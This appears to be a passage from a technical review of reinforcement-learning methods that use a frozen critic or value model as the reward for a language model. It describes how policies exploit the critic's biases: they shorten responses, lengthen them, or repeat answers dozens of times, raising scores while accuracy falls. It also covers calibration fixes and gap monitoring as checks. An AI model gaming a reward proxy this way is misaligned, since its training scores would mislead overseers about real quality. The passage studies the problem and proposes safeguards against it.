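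If the frozen values are exact for some policy, always choosing the action with the highest value does at least as well as that policy. This guarantee covers only one round of improvement, and it doesn't hold when the values are approximate.

Developers could in principle solve the problem by continually supplying fresh samples from the current policy as the input $\tau$. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) object in *$V_0$* that DVPO may fail to tell policies apart when their responses begin alike. Huang and colleagues call their own model "policy-agnostic" later in the paper, which is hard to reconcile with conditioning on the policy. They acknowledge that fixed guidance may fail if the policy changes a lot, and suggest refreshing the value model with new preference data. Scoring new responses with the old reward model would also address this particular problem, without new labels.

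Zhang and colleagues condition their value model on results instead of text. The model takes 256 earlier prompts, each with a record of whether the policy succeeded, and predicts the policy's success on a new prompt before the response begins. In a test on prompts it hadn't seen, the model picked the better of two versions of a policy 80–90% of the time, compared with 30–51% for an ordinary value model that they kept updating during training. But the record of successes and failures has to come from the original reward, so this approach still needs that reward.

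### A critic as the only reward

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, used a frozen critic as the reward, a method they call Reward-Free Policy Optimization (RFPO). Their critic learned from a verifier, a program that checks answers to mathematical problems, so no human preferences were involved. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with ordinary PPO for 800 steps, during which the critic was trained on about 563,000 checked responses. They then froze the critic and continued training the policy from step 700, using the critic's value at the last token of each response as the reward.

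Unlike DVPO, RFPO uses the values at earlier tokens only as a baseline. At the end of a finished response, there are no tokens left to generate, so the value does not depend on the policy, and the critic is in effect a reward model fitted to the verifier. The final value depends on the policy only when the length limit cuts a response off, which happened to a little over a quarter of the training responses.

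The critic scored a random correct response higher than a random incorrect one about 96% of the time, and about 84% of the time when both were attempts at the same problem. But it was biased against long responses. Average scores fell from 0.92 for the shortest correct responses to 0.61 for long ones, and from 0.37 to 0.17 for incorrect responses.

A policy that gets 60% of its answers right with long responses would earn $0.6 \times 0.61 + 0.4 \times 0.17 = 0.43$ on average. If those averages held, very short responses would earn more even if only 12% of them were correct. In an early run with the uncorrected score as the reward, responses became 73% shorter within 100 steps. Accuracy on held-out problems had fallen 17 points by then and 32 points by step 230.

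Li and colleagues then subtracted an estimate of the length bias from the score and used the result directly as the reward. The table shows accuracy on the 30 problems of AIME 2026, where the starting policy scored 21.2 and PPO with the verifier peaked at 25.0.

| Length correction | Peak accuracy (%) | Final accuracy (%) | Change in response length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.8 | 17.1 | −35% |
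| Varies up to 2,828 tokens, then constant | 24.2 | 22.1 | −4% |
| Varies up to 3,558 tokens, then constant | 25.4 | 19.6 | +13% |
| Full | 29.2 | 16.2 | +34% |

With the full correction, the policy first beat PPO with the verifier but ended below its starting point. The peak of 29.2 is partly luck, since it is the best of many noisy tests. Adjusting for this lowers it to 25.7, which is still higher than any of the later runs with a binary reward.

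Stronger length correction made the policy write longer responses instead of shorter ones, so each version left a length bias for the policy to exploit. By the end of the fully corrected run, responses stated their answer 68 times on average, up from 1.8, and 91% never finished their reasoning. The drop in accuracy tracked this repetition more closely than it tracked length. Li and colleagues don't claim that length alone caused accuracy to fall.

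### Calibration and a binary reward

The final version of RFPO gives each response a reward of 0 or 1:

$$\hat r = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } v - b(\ell) > c,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $v$ is the critic's score, $b(\ell)$ the correction for a response of length $\ell$, and $c$ a threshold. Li and colleagues fitted $b$ and $c$ to 512 responses that the verifier had checked. They sorted the responses into ten groups by length and measured how far the correct responses in each group scored from the average for all correct responses. They did the same for the incorrect responses, and $b(\ell)$ is the mean of the two differences. Treating correct and incorrect responses separately keeps the correction from erasing the real tendency of long responses to be wrong more often.

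The verifier accepted 53.5% of the 512 responses, and a threshold of 0.5215 makes the critic accept the same share. Their verdicts matched on 93.4% of the responses. A correct response that scores 0.9 now gets no more reward than one that scores 0.7, so shortening it does not increase the reward. Changing the length can still affect the reward only for responses near the threshold. Both parts of the rule matter, because with a fixed threshold of 0.6 and no length correction, responses still became 20% shorter in 100 steps and accuracy fell by 4 points.

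Three runs with the full rule lasted at least 310 steps, and response length stayed within 13% of its starting value. After 300 steps, one of these policies averaged 41.1% on four benchmarks, compared with 41.8% for PPO with the verifier and 40.0% for the starting policy. Li and colleagues describe this as matching PPO, but the starting policy had already trained on the verifier for 700 steps, and neither method improved it much. On one of the four benchmarks, AMC 2023, the RFPO score fell slightly, from 71.4 to 70.0.

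RFPO used 281 GPU-hours for 300 steps, compared with 388 for PPO. Nearly all of the saving comes from no longer updating the critic. Developers could save about as much by using the frozen critic only as a baseline and keeping the verifier's reward, which would also keep the critic's errors out of the objective. But they couldn't then train on problems without known answers or reward unfinished responses. Preparing the critic took another 939 GPU-hours, though that run also produced the starting policy.

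### What carries over to learned preferences

A policy could exploit a critic in the same way outside mathematics. Any value model fitted to a preference reward model will have some errors linked to features that the policy controls, such as length, tone or repetition. If the value model is the objective, the policy can raise its score by changing those features without improving its responses.

RFPO's remedy is harder to transfer because it relies on knowing which responses are correct, both to separate length bias from real differences in quality and to set the threshold. Preferences don't divide responses into correct and incorrect, and they don't determine the reward's absolute level, so they supply no natural threshold. A binary reward would also treat acceptable and excellent responses alike, although people's comparisons distinguish them.

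One could instead correct the value model against the reward model, by checking whether the value model's output varies with length among responses that the reward model scores equally. This would remove only the length bias that the value model had added. If the reward model itself is biased towards long responses, the corrected value model will be too.

### Tracking the gap during training

Both cases suggest that it is safer to keep scoring samples with the original reward and track how far the value model departs from it. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) used this design to study flawed verifiers. It trained a policy on a flawed verifier while an exact one scored every response, so the divergence was visible at each step.

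Li and colleagues recorded the same kind of gap in their runs:

| Reward | Critic's average minus verifier's average | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected score | rose from 0.19 to 0.70 | fell by 32 points |
| Uncorrected score, responses limited to 1,024 tokens | about 0.4 from the start | fell from 49% to 39% |
| Score with full length correction | within 0.075 of zero | AIME rose to 29%, then fell to 16% |
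| Binary reward | rose from 0.005–0.01 to 0.045–0.054 | roughly steady |

The gap showed the two failures with the uncorrected score and a slower problem in the binary runs. Over 300 steps, the share of training answers that the verifier accepted rose by only one or two points while the gap grew by about four, so most of the increase in reward didn't come from more correct answers. The critic still ranked responses as well as before, but its threshold had become too lenient for the new policy.

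The average gap did not reveal the decline of the fully corrected run. Even the verifier's scores on training problems did not clearly show it, with 43% correct at the first step, 53% at the peak and 50% near the end. The decline did show in tests on held-out problems with a longer length limit, so the check needs held-out prompts and full-length responses as well as the training samples.

Sample size also limits how small a drift can be detected. If the critic and the verifier disagree on about 7% of responses, the standard error of the gap is roughly 2.6 points with 100 independent responses and 0.8 points with 1,000. A four-point drift would be hard to detect with only 100 responses.

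For a preference reward model, the average gap means little by itself because the level of the reward is arbitrary. Developers can instead take two responses to the same prompt and compare the difference in value with the difference in reward. This tests return-difference consistency on fresh samples from the current policy. Methods like DVPO also need a test on unfinished responses. Developers can have the policy finish the same response several times, score the completions with the reward model and compare the average score with the value model's prediction. Shan and colleagues measured their critics' accuracy this way, but used a verifier to score the completions.

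Once the gap starts to grow, developers can bring the original reward back into training. In one of Li and colleagues' runs, the verifier scored a random half of the responses and the critic scored the rest, and the gap ended at 1.3 points instead of about 5. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes another correction, which audits some responses for correctness and uses the results to adjust the updates. In simple one-step tasks, it reduced exploitation of the verifier's errors and increased the share of correct responses.
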